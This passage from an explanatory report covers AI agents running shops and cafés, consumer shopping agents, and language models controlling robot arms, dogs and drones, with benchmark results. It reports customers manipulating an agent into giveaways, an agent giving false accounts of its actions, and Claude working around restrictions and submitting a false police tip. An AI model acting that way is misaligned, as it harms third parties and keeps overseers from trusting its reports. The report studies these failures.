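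Manipulation by customers has proved harder to fix. In the first phase of Project Vend, people talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. In the second, an employee said his whole part of the company had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius accepted his account without evidence and announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine in their newsroom, and the reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation.

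Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice when they should act like a shopkeeper. Later models are somewhat better at refusing. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna gave a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a promised video but turned down a similar request for a candle. But progress has not been steady. An Andon Labs co-founder wrote in a post reproduced on Backlist that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7, partly because it was less robust against adversarial agents.

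Other failures happened because the agent lost track of something it had been told or had decided. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a shop's full history soon exceeds that limit, so the agent has to write notes and look them up later. Claudius once announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

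On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. The next morning it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

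Luna has been more stable, but it still forgets things. It scheduled no staff for the shop's opening day. It also wrote an attendance policy, then forgot it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

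The attendance policy was already in Luna's records, so more storage would not have helped. Luna had to realise that the policy was relevant when someone was late. In Project Vend, Anthropic solved part of this problem by showing Claudius the cost of an item whenever it looked at its stock. That works for information a designer knows the agent will need, but a manager also has to remember things that nobody expected to matter.

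Some errors had more to do with the physical setting. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling. The staff put the odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

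More information alone would not have prevented all of these mistakes. Mona may not have known that the café had no stove, but canned tomatoes are a poor choice for a fresh sandwich in any kitchen. A model would probably say so if asked directly, so this looks like another case of an agent failing to use what it knows. In San Francisco, Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to pick it up, even after the clerk has corrected it.

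There is little evidence that newer models make fewer of these physical errors. Vending-Bench cannot measure them, because its simulated vending machine has no stove or floor for a model to misjudge. According to an Andon Labs co-founder cited by Fortune, the original vending machine now runs well, and simpler operations go better than complex ones. But a vending machine gives a model much less to misunderstand than a kitchen does.

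### Hiring people for errands

Luna and Mona show that an agent can recruit people for ongoing physical work. But the arrangement depends heavily on Andon Labs, which formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and gave false accounts of what it had done in the shop. The OECD's entry is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the reports from people who visited.

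There is much less evidence on one-off errands. YeckehZaare's audit of job listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, counted offers of work rather than finished jobs. After cancellations, at most 375 of the 779 listings could have led to completed work, and some of those may have had no takers. Few of the listings named an agent or bot as the requester, so people probably completed few errands for agents through them.

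An agent that hires a stranger also lacks a safeguard that Luna has. The clerk at Andon Market can ignore a bad instruction because he knows the shop and will still have a job tomorrow. A stranger paid a fixed amount for a photograph has less reason to point out that the instruction makes no sense.

### Agents that shop for their users

Far more people use agents that act on their personal accounts. OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, after launching them in September on more expensive plans. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request each time. They work through whatever accounts the user connects, so connecting only a calendar is much less risky than also connecting email and a bank card.

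Meta offers a rival agent called Muse. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) cites Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. That figure does not show how much people trust Muse to do for them, because it counts accounts rather than purchases or messages.

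Buying something for one person is easier for an agent than running a shop, because the user can state what she wants. She can also often return a bad purchase. But rare errors add up across many users. If 10 million people each let an agent make one purchase a week, and one purchase in a thousand was wrong, agents would make 10,000 wrong purchases a week. A mistaken email can be worse than the wrong pair of shoes, because the user cannot take it back.

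People talked Claudius into selling too cheaply, and dishonest sellers have just as much reason to talk consumers' agents into paying too much. Vending-Bench 2 tests something close to this with its dishonest suppliers. The setback with Opus 4.8 therefore matters to shoppers too, because a newer model may be easier to cheat even if it is better overall.

In September 2026 Andon Labs began opening its own system to more businesses by releasing Pion, a research preview with a waiting list. Pion lets people hand a company to agents with access to email, telephone, banking and a browser. Andon Labs says it wants to find out when AI systems will be able to acquire resources in the real world on their own, because a system with harmful goals could use the money it earned to pursue them. It accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues for building strong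 automatic monitoring first.

### A false tip to the police

An agent can affect real institutions even when nobody means to deploy it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the wider problem on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

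An AI agent can easily contact the police during a test. If the tester gives it a browser with live internet access and it reaches a public tip form, the harness will carry out its request to fill in and submit the form. These forms accept messages from strangers, so the agent doesn't need to log in or steal credentials. The police then receive what looks like a message from a member of the public.

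Earlier experiments prevented this by limiting the agent's tools. In the original Vending-Bench, an old Claude model concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. The message reached no one, because the bank account and the email existed only in the simulation. Claudius's emails to Anthropic's security staff didn't reach anyone either, because its email tool could not send real messages. An agent with a live browser can make the same kind of mistake and contact a real detective.

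The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. But the company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). If an officer had taken the tip seriously, police could have investigated it for weeks before anyone knew a language model had written it.

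Such an action is easy to miss when a tester or scoring program checks only the final result, because an agent can submit a form on the way to a correct answer. What the agent sends has to be checked too, preferably before it leaves the test system. A harness could hold every form and email until a person or another program approved it, though that would slow down tests with thousands of runs.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents the evaluations from producing another false tip, but it also makes them less realistic. An agent that behaves well on a copy of a website may behave differently on the real one, and users of Dots and Muse are already connecting their agents to real accounts.

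## Can a general-purpose language model control a robot?

Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, has to ask a clerk to pick up a "coaster" it sees on the shop floor, which is actually an electrical cover. With a robot, Luna could try to pick it up and find that it is fixed in place. Language models have only recently become good enough for this to be worth trying. In tests published in July 2026, they almost always failed when they had to move a robot arm directly. In November, one model using real arms succeeded in about two fifths of its attempts at a different set of tasks.

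### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

The oldest way is to have the language model plan while other software controls the robot's movements. Google researchers released one such system, SayCan, in April 2022. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that the model broke a job into small steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot would need to get a rag and then go to the spill. The model's general knowledge helped it rule out poor choices, such as using a placemat as a rag.

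SayCan also had to avoid steps that the robot couldn't carry out. The robot had a fixed list of skills. For each skill, SayCan multiplied the language model's estimate that this was a useful next step by a separate estimate of the robot's chance of success from where it stood. Here are two skills with invented numbers:

- Pick up a rag: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, because no rag is within reach.
- Go to the cupboard: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

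The robot would go to the cupboard, and SayCan would then score the whole list again. But movement turned out to be a bigger obstacle than planning. A robot can't carry out even a good plan if it lacks a skill that the plan needs. For example, it can only follow the step "Take the guard off the pump" if someone has already taught it to undo screws.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, learns a robot's movements from demonstrations. Google announced the first one, RT-2, in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company started with a model that already understood text and images, then trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations. People had recorded these over 17 months by steering 13 robots through tasks in three test kitchens.

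RT-2 received an instruction and a camera image and output eight numbers, such as 1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217. The first number indicated whether the task was over. The next three gave a position for the gripper, the three after that gave its rotation, and the last set how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches, the model received the same instruction with a new image, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times.

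In one test, RT-2 moved a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift. She appeared nowhere in the robot demonstrations, so the model must have learned to connect her name to her face in its earlier training. It used that general knowledge to direct a physical action, but it had learned the movements from demonstrations in the kitchens. The largest version of RT-2 was also slow, issuing only one to three commands a second.

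In the newest method, the same general-purpose model that answers questions and writes software also controls the robot, without needing demonstrations. It writes either the gripper's next position or a program that moves the robot.

### From camera image to joint movement and back

Suppose a general-purpose model has to put a red block in a bowl with a robot arm. One cycle goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, a camera image and the gripper's current position.
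2. The model finds the block in the image and estimates where it is. It might then write a command to move the gripper 12 cm forward and 4 cm to the left, staying 10 cm above the table.
3. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there. Engineers call this calculation inverse kinematics.
4. The arm's motor controllers turn the joints to those angles, correcting small errors many times a second.
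5. The harness takes a new picture and sends it to the model with the new position and, on some arms, readings from force sensors. If the gripper has stopped 2 cm to the right of the block, the next command moves it 2 cm to the left.

Further cycles lower the gripper, close it, lift the block, carry it over the bowl and let go.

Inverse kinematics is easiest to see in an arm with two straight sections, of lengths a and b, that meet at an elbow. If the gripper has to be a distance r from the shoulder, the elbow angle E follows from the law of cosines:

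cos E = (a² + b² − r²) / 2ab

An arm with two 30 cm sections needs an elbow angle of about 120° to reach a block 52 cm away and 60° to reach one 30 cm away. Real arms have more joints and harder equations, but the model doesn't have to solve them. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on early trials of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes the same arrangement, with the model giving gripper positions and the software beneath it moving the joints.

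When the model writes a program, the program can run the cycle without calling the model each time. The program can react as fast as the computer allows, and the model revises it afterward based on what happened. This works as long as the program is written to handle the situations that arise. Models also depend heavily on the functions available to them. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports on a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models wrote control code for seven tasks that involved handling objects. The models failed without ready-made functions designed by people, but did much better when they could debug their programs and save useful functions for later.

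### The controls matter as much as the model

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using the same models. The models attempted simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. When they had to specify every movement of the gripper, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. Newer models reached and touched the right object more often, but usually lost it later.

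The models did far better when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. But every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the models kept interfering with movements that would have worked. Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, interfered more than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and got worse results.

Berman and colleagues then set three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete even once by itself. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share of them, and its tendency to override MolmoAct was useful here. A general-purpose model seems to help most when a specialised controller meets something its training did not cover, and it would help more if it could detect such cases.

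Legged robots showed an even larger difference between control methods. No model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, either by setting the joints directly or by writing a program. Several wrote programs that balanced a simulated robot dog for nearly two seconds. When the dog had a ready-made walking controller and the models only chose its speed and direction, the better models could steer it through simple courses.

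Longer reasoning made little difference to most of the results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 on the navigation tests, however much it was allowed to reason. Mythos Preview was an exception, scoring from 40.2 to 54.1. Small pieces of information about position often helped more. A movable cursor that reported the object beneath it and its distance raised Mythos Preview's success on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. A compass reading improved navigation in every configuration the researchers tried.

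These models evidently had trouble locating things, which more reasoning can't fix. The same weakness appeared on a real robot dog. No model steered it through a full lap of an office corridor using only the camera, often because the model missed a turn or wrongly inferred that the robot had already taken one. While searching for a table, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass until someone stopped it.

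### A robot dog and a drone

In Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 alone was about 20 times as fast as the better of the two human teams on the tasks people had finished. That looks more impressive than the results above, but Opus 4.7 never had to coordinate the robot dog's legs, because the dog came with its own walking controller. Most of the job was connecting a laptop to the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and writing a program that detected the ball.

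Connecting to the robot was hard for people mainly because there were several ways to do it and much of the advice online was wrong. In the first round of Project Fetch, the team without Claude dismissed the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Opus 4.7 quickly found a good method, and much of its code worked the first time. It wrote 1,045 lines, compared with 10,309 from the team that had Claude's help.

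Opus 4.7 still couldn't bring the ball back, but Ilie and colleagues think Claude very probably could with more time and a better harness. They also say Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, so the progress until then came from general improvements.

Project Pilot tested a flying robot on a job with more obvious uses, good and bad. Anthropic and Andon Labs asked models to fly a small drone through an office, find a person from a photograph and follow that person. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts:

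- **Reconstruct:** turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles.
- **Localise:** match the drone's current view to a place on the map.
- **Navigate:** plan a route between rooms and correct it during the flight.
- **Detect:** find the person in the video.
- **Follow:** keep the person in view at a steady distance.

Andon Labs' staff and coding agents wrote a working solution to each of the five parts, which set the standard for the models. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested in simulation. In ten runs, it met the standard at least once on every part except reconstruction, where the best models reached about 47% of the standard. Its average run met the standard on only three parts.

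On the real drone, Fable 5 detected and followed a person better than Andon Labs' own software did, but it could not get from room to room. Because of errors in its map, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it. Every later part of the job depends on the map, so poor mapping was enough to make the whole job fail. For the same reason, better mapping could suddenly enable a model to do the whole job.

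The drone flew slowly in a single office with few people, so the test is weak evidence about crowds or open streets. But it shows that a model can accomplish a lot by adapting known methods. For example, Fable 5 used the lines between the floor tiles to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees.

### GPT-6 Astra and autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and showed it making 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. Roboticists wondered whether a model that understood space so well could also control a robot arm. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave it an arm that costs about $150, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By its fifth attempt, it had painted a good likeness. Wenli Xiao, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the model used an arm to do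 the task the same way on the first try.

People share demonstrations that work, so trials that count both successes and failures are better evidence. In one set of trials that 机器之心 describes, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The puzzle piece has to be placed precisely, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

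Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells data to AI developers. When Astra watched the camera and chose the movements itself, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. In a separate, simpler test, it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements with text descriptions, and it succeeded only 25% of the time. Astra evidently does better when it can see the scene and adjust than when it has to choose from a preset list.

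Williams reports that Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of two VLAs trained specifically to move robots: π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and MolmoAct2 from the Allen Institute for AI. A study summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) combined Astra with π0.5, and the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts at a selection of RoboDojo's tasks, so a model could lead the benchmark without being good at most of it.

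The next version did much better. XDOF, a robotics company, runs a benchmark called Ember-0, which has 16 tasks for real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later. The new model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI system had done on this benchmark before. Earlier systems had failed to unfold the T-shirt in 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects the benchmark to become too easy for models soon.

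### Playing the piano and loading the dishwasher

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics, a first test of language models on physical robot arms. In November it followed with a test on a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model gets five practice attempts and may keep only the notes and programs it writes. It then makes ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. A complete success scores 100, and partial progress earns part of that.

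| Model | Score | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra got perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

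The piano and the abacus require some thought, but their parts stay where they are. Once a model has found the keys, it can write a program that presses them in any order. A shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it, so the program has to handle a different shape each time. Dishes are rigid, which makes the dishwasher result more surprising. The robot has to hold a dish at the right angle while reaching into a confined space, and it probably loses accuracy as it does so.

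RoboColiseum, another simulated test, tests following instructions and handling objects separately. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general-purpose models used the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra second with 75.99%, effectively a tie. General-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four lost to a specialised model called Paimon at general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

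In one failed task, the robot had to lift a cooking pot with both arms. The model recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble. The model could evidently make the right movement after a short reminder, and it would almost certainly answer correctly if someone asked how to carry a pot. 新智元 concludes that language models lack physical common sense, but this failure looks more like those in Li and colleagues' study, where agents had the facts they needed and failed to use them.

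The researchers also removed parts of the harness to see what the models relied on. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the time per task rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.3. Without a record of earlier moves, Astra succeeded with two of four arrangements of blocks, compared with all four for the full system. In both failures it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. The numbers are small, but Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games also fell when it lost its usual memory.

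### The Robot Intelligence Index

Each of these tests uses different robots and tasks, so their scores can't simply be averaged. Playground, a company that offers evaluations to robot developers, combines many of them in its Robot Intelligence Index. The index asks how often one system outscores another on the same benchmark. If one system leads another by d points, its odds of scoring higher are

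odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1, 400 points means 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares the leading systems with π0, the best in the index in October 2024. The leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, rated 2051, now outscores π0 at odds of about 100 to 1. These odds measure only which system scores higher, so a system can be far ahead of π0 and still fail at most hard tasks.

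Language models now hold the top two places in the index, ahead of every specialised system. They usually control robots by writing code, so models that are better at coding would be expected to control robots better. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding benchmarks and the index, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. Part of this correlation probably exists because newer models are better at nearly everything, as with the correlations between reasoning tests and computer tasks.

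The latest leaders do much better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to models released before October and measured how far the new ones lie above it:

| Model | Points above the trend for coding | Points above the trend for coding and general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 362 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 237 | 198 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 186 |

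The measure of general intelligence is Artificial Analysis' index of benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's surplus of 382 points is very large, since 400 points mean tenfold odds. The figures for Sol are less certain because it has a rating on only one robot benchmark. Gemini 4 Carbon improved far more at coding over its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, than GPT-6.2 Astra did over GPT-6 Astra. But Carbon gained only 70 points on the robot index, while GPT-6.2 Astra gained 317.

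Playground believes that AI companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, though it accepts that public results cannot confirm this. If so, the models' skill with robots comes partly from general reasoning and partly from practice with robots. A better sense of three-dimensional space could also explain some of the gain, and coding tests hardly measure it. On either explanation, a model's scores in mathematics or programming are a poor guide to how well it will control a robot.

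### What a finished task costs

Low reliability makes a robot slow and expensive. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a finished task costs c/p on average, and the same formula applies to time. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's trials with real robots, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten. Playground puts each finished task at about $115 in model use and 30 minutes, so a single attempt should cost about $11.50 and take three minutes.

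| Success rate | Average attempts needed | Cost per finished task | Time per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $115 | 30 min |
| 25% | 4 | $46 | 12 min |
| 90% | 1.1 | about $13 | just over 3 min |

Playground gives about $12 and 3 minutes for the last row, presumably because it uses unrounded figures. It forecasts that the best system will reach that row within a year if progress continues at its pace since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best system would reach only the 25% row in that time. Neither forecast assumes that models become faster or cheaper to run, so the actual savings could be larger.

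The faster forecast depends on very little data. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within eight days of each other and together added 281 points to the leading score, a fivefold increase in the odds. Many easy gains may remain if companies have only just begun to train for robots, or these two models may already have taken most of them. Playground benefits from interest in robot testing, although it publishes the slower forecast alongside the faster one.

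The calculation also leaves out the damage done by failed attempts. If each failure breaks something worth $20, a finished task costs (c + 20(1 − p))/p, which is $295 when one attempt in ten succeeds and $15 when nine in ten do. Someone also has to notice the failure and put everything back for the next attempt.

### Speed, force and simulation

Astra often stops for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. Haoxiang You, a roboticist at Yale, told Williams that it was "not very useful" yet, even though its abilities had shocked people in the field. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They paused the simulation while the model computed each command, which isn't possible with a real robot. When someone let Astra take over a four-legged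 robot's walking at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds, according to 机器之心.

These delays matter most when something else is moving. A ball rolling at half a metre a second travels between 1.25 and 2.5 metres while the model prepares one command. At 83 commands a second, the ball would travel 6 millimetres between commands. An arm that has stopped above a stationary block can wait, so language models have made more progress controlling robot arms than legs.

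A language model can plan while a faster controller moves the robot. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes such a system for tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has gone out of view. Astra chooses the next sub-goal, π0.5 controls the movements, and a small model checks whether the sub-goal is complete. The system succeeded in 79% of attempts, about 35 percentage points more than the best comparable system. It called Astra fewer than four times per attempt, about once every 22 seconds. SayCan divided the work the same way, but with a worse planner and a much worse controller. Google's Gemini Robotics also pairs a large model with a smaller one for movement (*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, 2026).

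Researchers disagree about whether robots will always need the second model. Chong Zhang, at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually both reason and control movement. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, points out that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on a robot. A robot that depended on it entirely could not function without an internet connection, so it would probably still need a small model on board.

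Contact with objects is difficult for a different reason. When an object blocks an arm from reaching its commanded position, the arm pushes against it, much as a spring does. The force is F = kd, where k is the arm's stiffness and d is the distance between the gripper's actual and commanded positions. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, a 2 mm error produces 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. A 1 cm error produces 50 newtons, which could easily crack a plate.

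An error of 1 cm does no harm while the gripper is moving through empty space, and the next picture will reveal it. Once the parts touch, the gripper often hides the place where they meet, and a picture doesn't show how hard they are pressing. A person feels a puzzle piece catch on the edge and wiggles it until it drops in. A model that gets a few force readings after each movement has much less information, and the piece may already have jammed by the time they arrive. Sliding a new coupling onto a pump's shaft would pose the same problem.

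Precision is improving, though. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months the leading system's odds of success on those tasks rose 21-fold. Astra's perfect score with the conveyor also shows that a language model can fit parts together, at least in simulation.

A simulator can misrepresent friction, soft materials and the way objects bend or slip, and nothing physical breaks when a simulated robot fails. It also contains only what its designers thought to include. In a real office, Berman and colleagues' robot dog came across a small bin, which Opus 4.6 treated as safely to one side. The dog walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

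Models do not always do worse in real trials than in simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra used two robot arms to unfold a real T-shirt in the same month that no model could get laundry into a machine in simulation. However, the tasks and robots were different, and the simulated robot was a humanoid, which has to control its whole body as well as its hands.

### Dangerous instructions

A model that controls a robot arm can injure people. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve put three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the VLA MolmoAct2) in control of real two-armed robots and gave them five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task.

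A model can accept a hazardous instruction and then fail to carry it out, so a trial without a refusal did not necessarily end with the hazardous task completed. Such failures probably prevent some harm that refusals do not, but this protection will weaken as success rates rise. Popular AI argues that the machine itself needs safety limits because a model's refusals are unreliable. For example, a cap on force in the arm's motor controller works whether or not the model recognises the danger.

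## How much useful work do robots do outside the laboratory?

Most working robots need very little AI. A typical factory arm welds the same joint on thousands of car frames, repeating movements that an engineer programmed, and it succeeds because every frame arrives in the same position. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) counts more than a million robotic machines at Amazon, most with limited autonomy. Robots that perceive their surroundings and choose their own actions are much rarer. Some drive taxis, inspect pipelines or pick products off warehouse shelves, but few of those in homes do anything beyond cleaning floors and mowing lawns.

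### Fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain assessed robots' performance on 14 tasks in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group. They excluded robots that follow a script or that a person steers. For each task, they chose the robot that did it best, whether a humanoid, an arm, a drone or a wheeled robot, and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places.

| Stage | What robots can do | Tasks |
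|---|---|---|
| Production | The task, commercially and at a profit to the user | Picking varied items in a warehouse; travelling underwater |
| Pilot | The task, for real users in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
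| Significant limits in the laboratory | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

A company could make an impressive video about almost any of these tasks without having a robot that can finish it. One robot has dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin, and another has carried a bag out of a building by lift, but neither took the bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut. The best furniture-assembly robot positions only one type of plank, and a person drives all the screws.

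A task's stage also depends on how the task is defined. To pass the cooking task, a robot has to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which is harder than making one sandwich. An easier definition would have put cooking a stage higher.

Robots have improved at some of their weaker tasks since February, mostly in tests. Playground's index shows a sharp improvement in the autumn in precise movements, which are relevant to inserting small objects. GPT-6.2 Astra can unfold a T-shirt and tie a knot, but it still fails in more than half of its attempts on that benchmark, whereas Rivière and Denain require more than 99% success for warehouse picking. Robots have probably improved least at kitchen work, since even the best language models could rarely get a dish into a simulated rack. Furniture assembly and cooking should have become easier to plan, because the models that now control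 robots plan well, but a person or robot still has to do the physical work.

Average success rates on household tasks are hard to interpret because they depend mostly on which tasks the testers choose. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Yet the robotics company Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

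### Why travelling came first

All three travelling tasks in the review had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with one of the 11 others. Rivière and Denain give three reasons. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The only contact forces it has to control when travelling are those under its wheels or feet. And a route learned in simulation usually works in reality, whereas simulators often misrepresent how objects slip and bend.

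A travelling robot can also recover from mistakes more easily than one that handles objects. It can correct a drift by measuring its position again and steering back, but a robot that breaks a glass by squeezing too hard cannot undo the damage.

This tolerance for error lets robots travel in hostile places. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where radio signals from Earth take too long to arrive for a person to steer it. Caterpillar and Komatsu have put thousands of driverless trucks to work in remote mines. Hydrus, an underwater robot that costs $45,000, films pipes and cables at depths up to 300 metres, although its battery lasts only two hours.

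Robots still deliver food only in small zones. Wheeled robots have delivered for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, Just Eat uses four-legged robots in the United Kingdom, and drones deliver in a few American cities. The wheeled robots are generally reliable, but they occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road.

Driverless taxis are a much bigger business. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and now operates in 15 US cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The best recent figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. These are his totals for July to September:

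| Waymo in California | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 47.9% |
| Stops for remote help | 161,824 |
| Collisions, including minor contact | 201 |

The cars therefore stopped for help from Waymo's staff about once every 206 miles, or four times per 100 rides. That is rare enough for one staff member to look after many cars, but the service could not run without them. The cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that the regulator has published in this form. This rate is not comparable with ordinary accident statistics, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and human drivers seldom report a scraped bumper.

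Waymo's growth has been uneven. It kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July, and rides fell in the summer. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week across all its cities in March and was still saying "over half a million" in November. Waymo is also expensive to run. Hong reports that Alphabet's division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. The division contains other businesses and Waymo is expanding quickly, so the loss does not show whether an established taxi service in one city can pay for itself.

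### Why warehouses are ahead of homes

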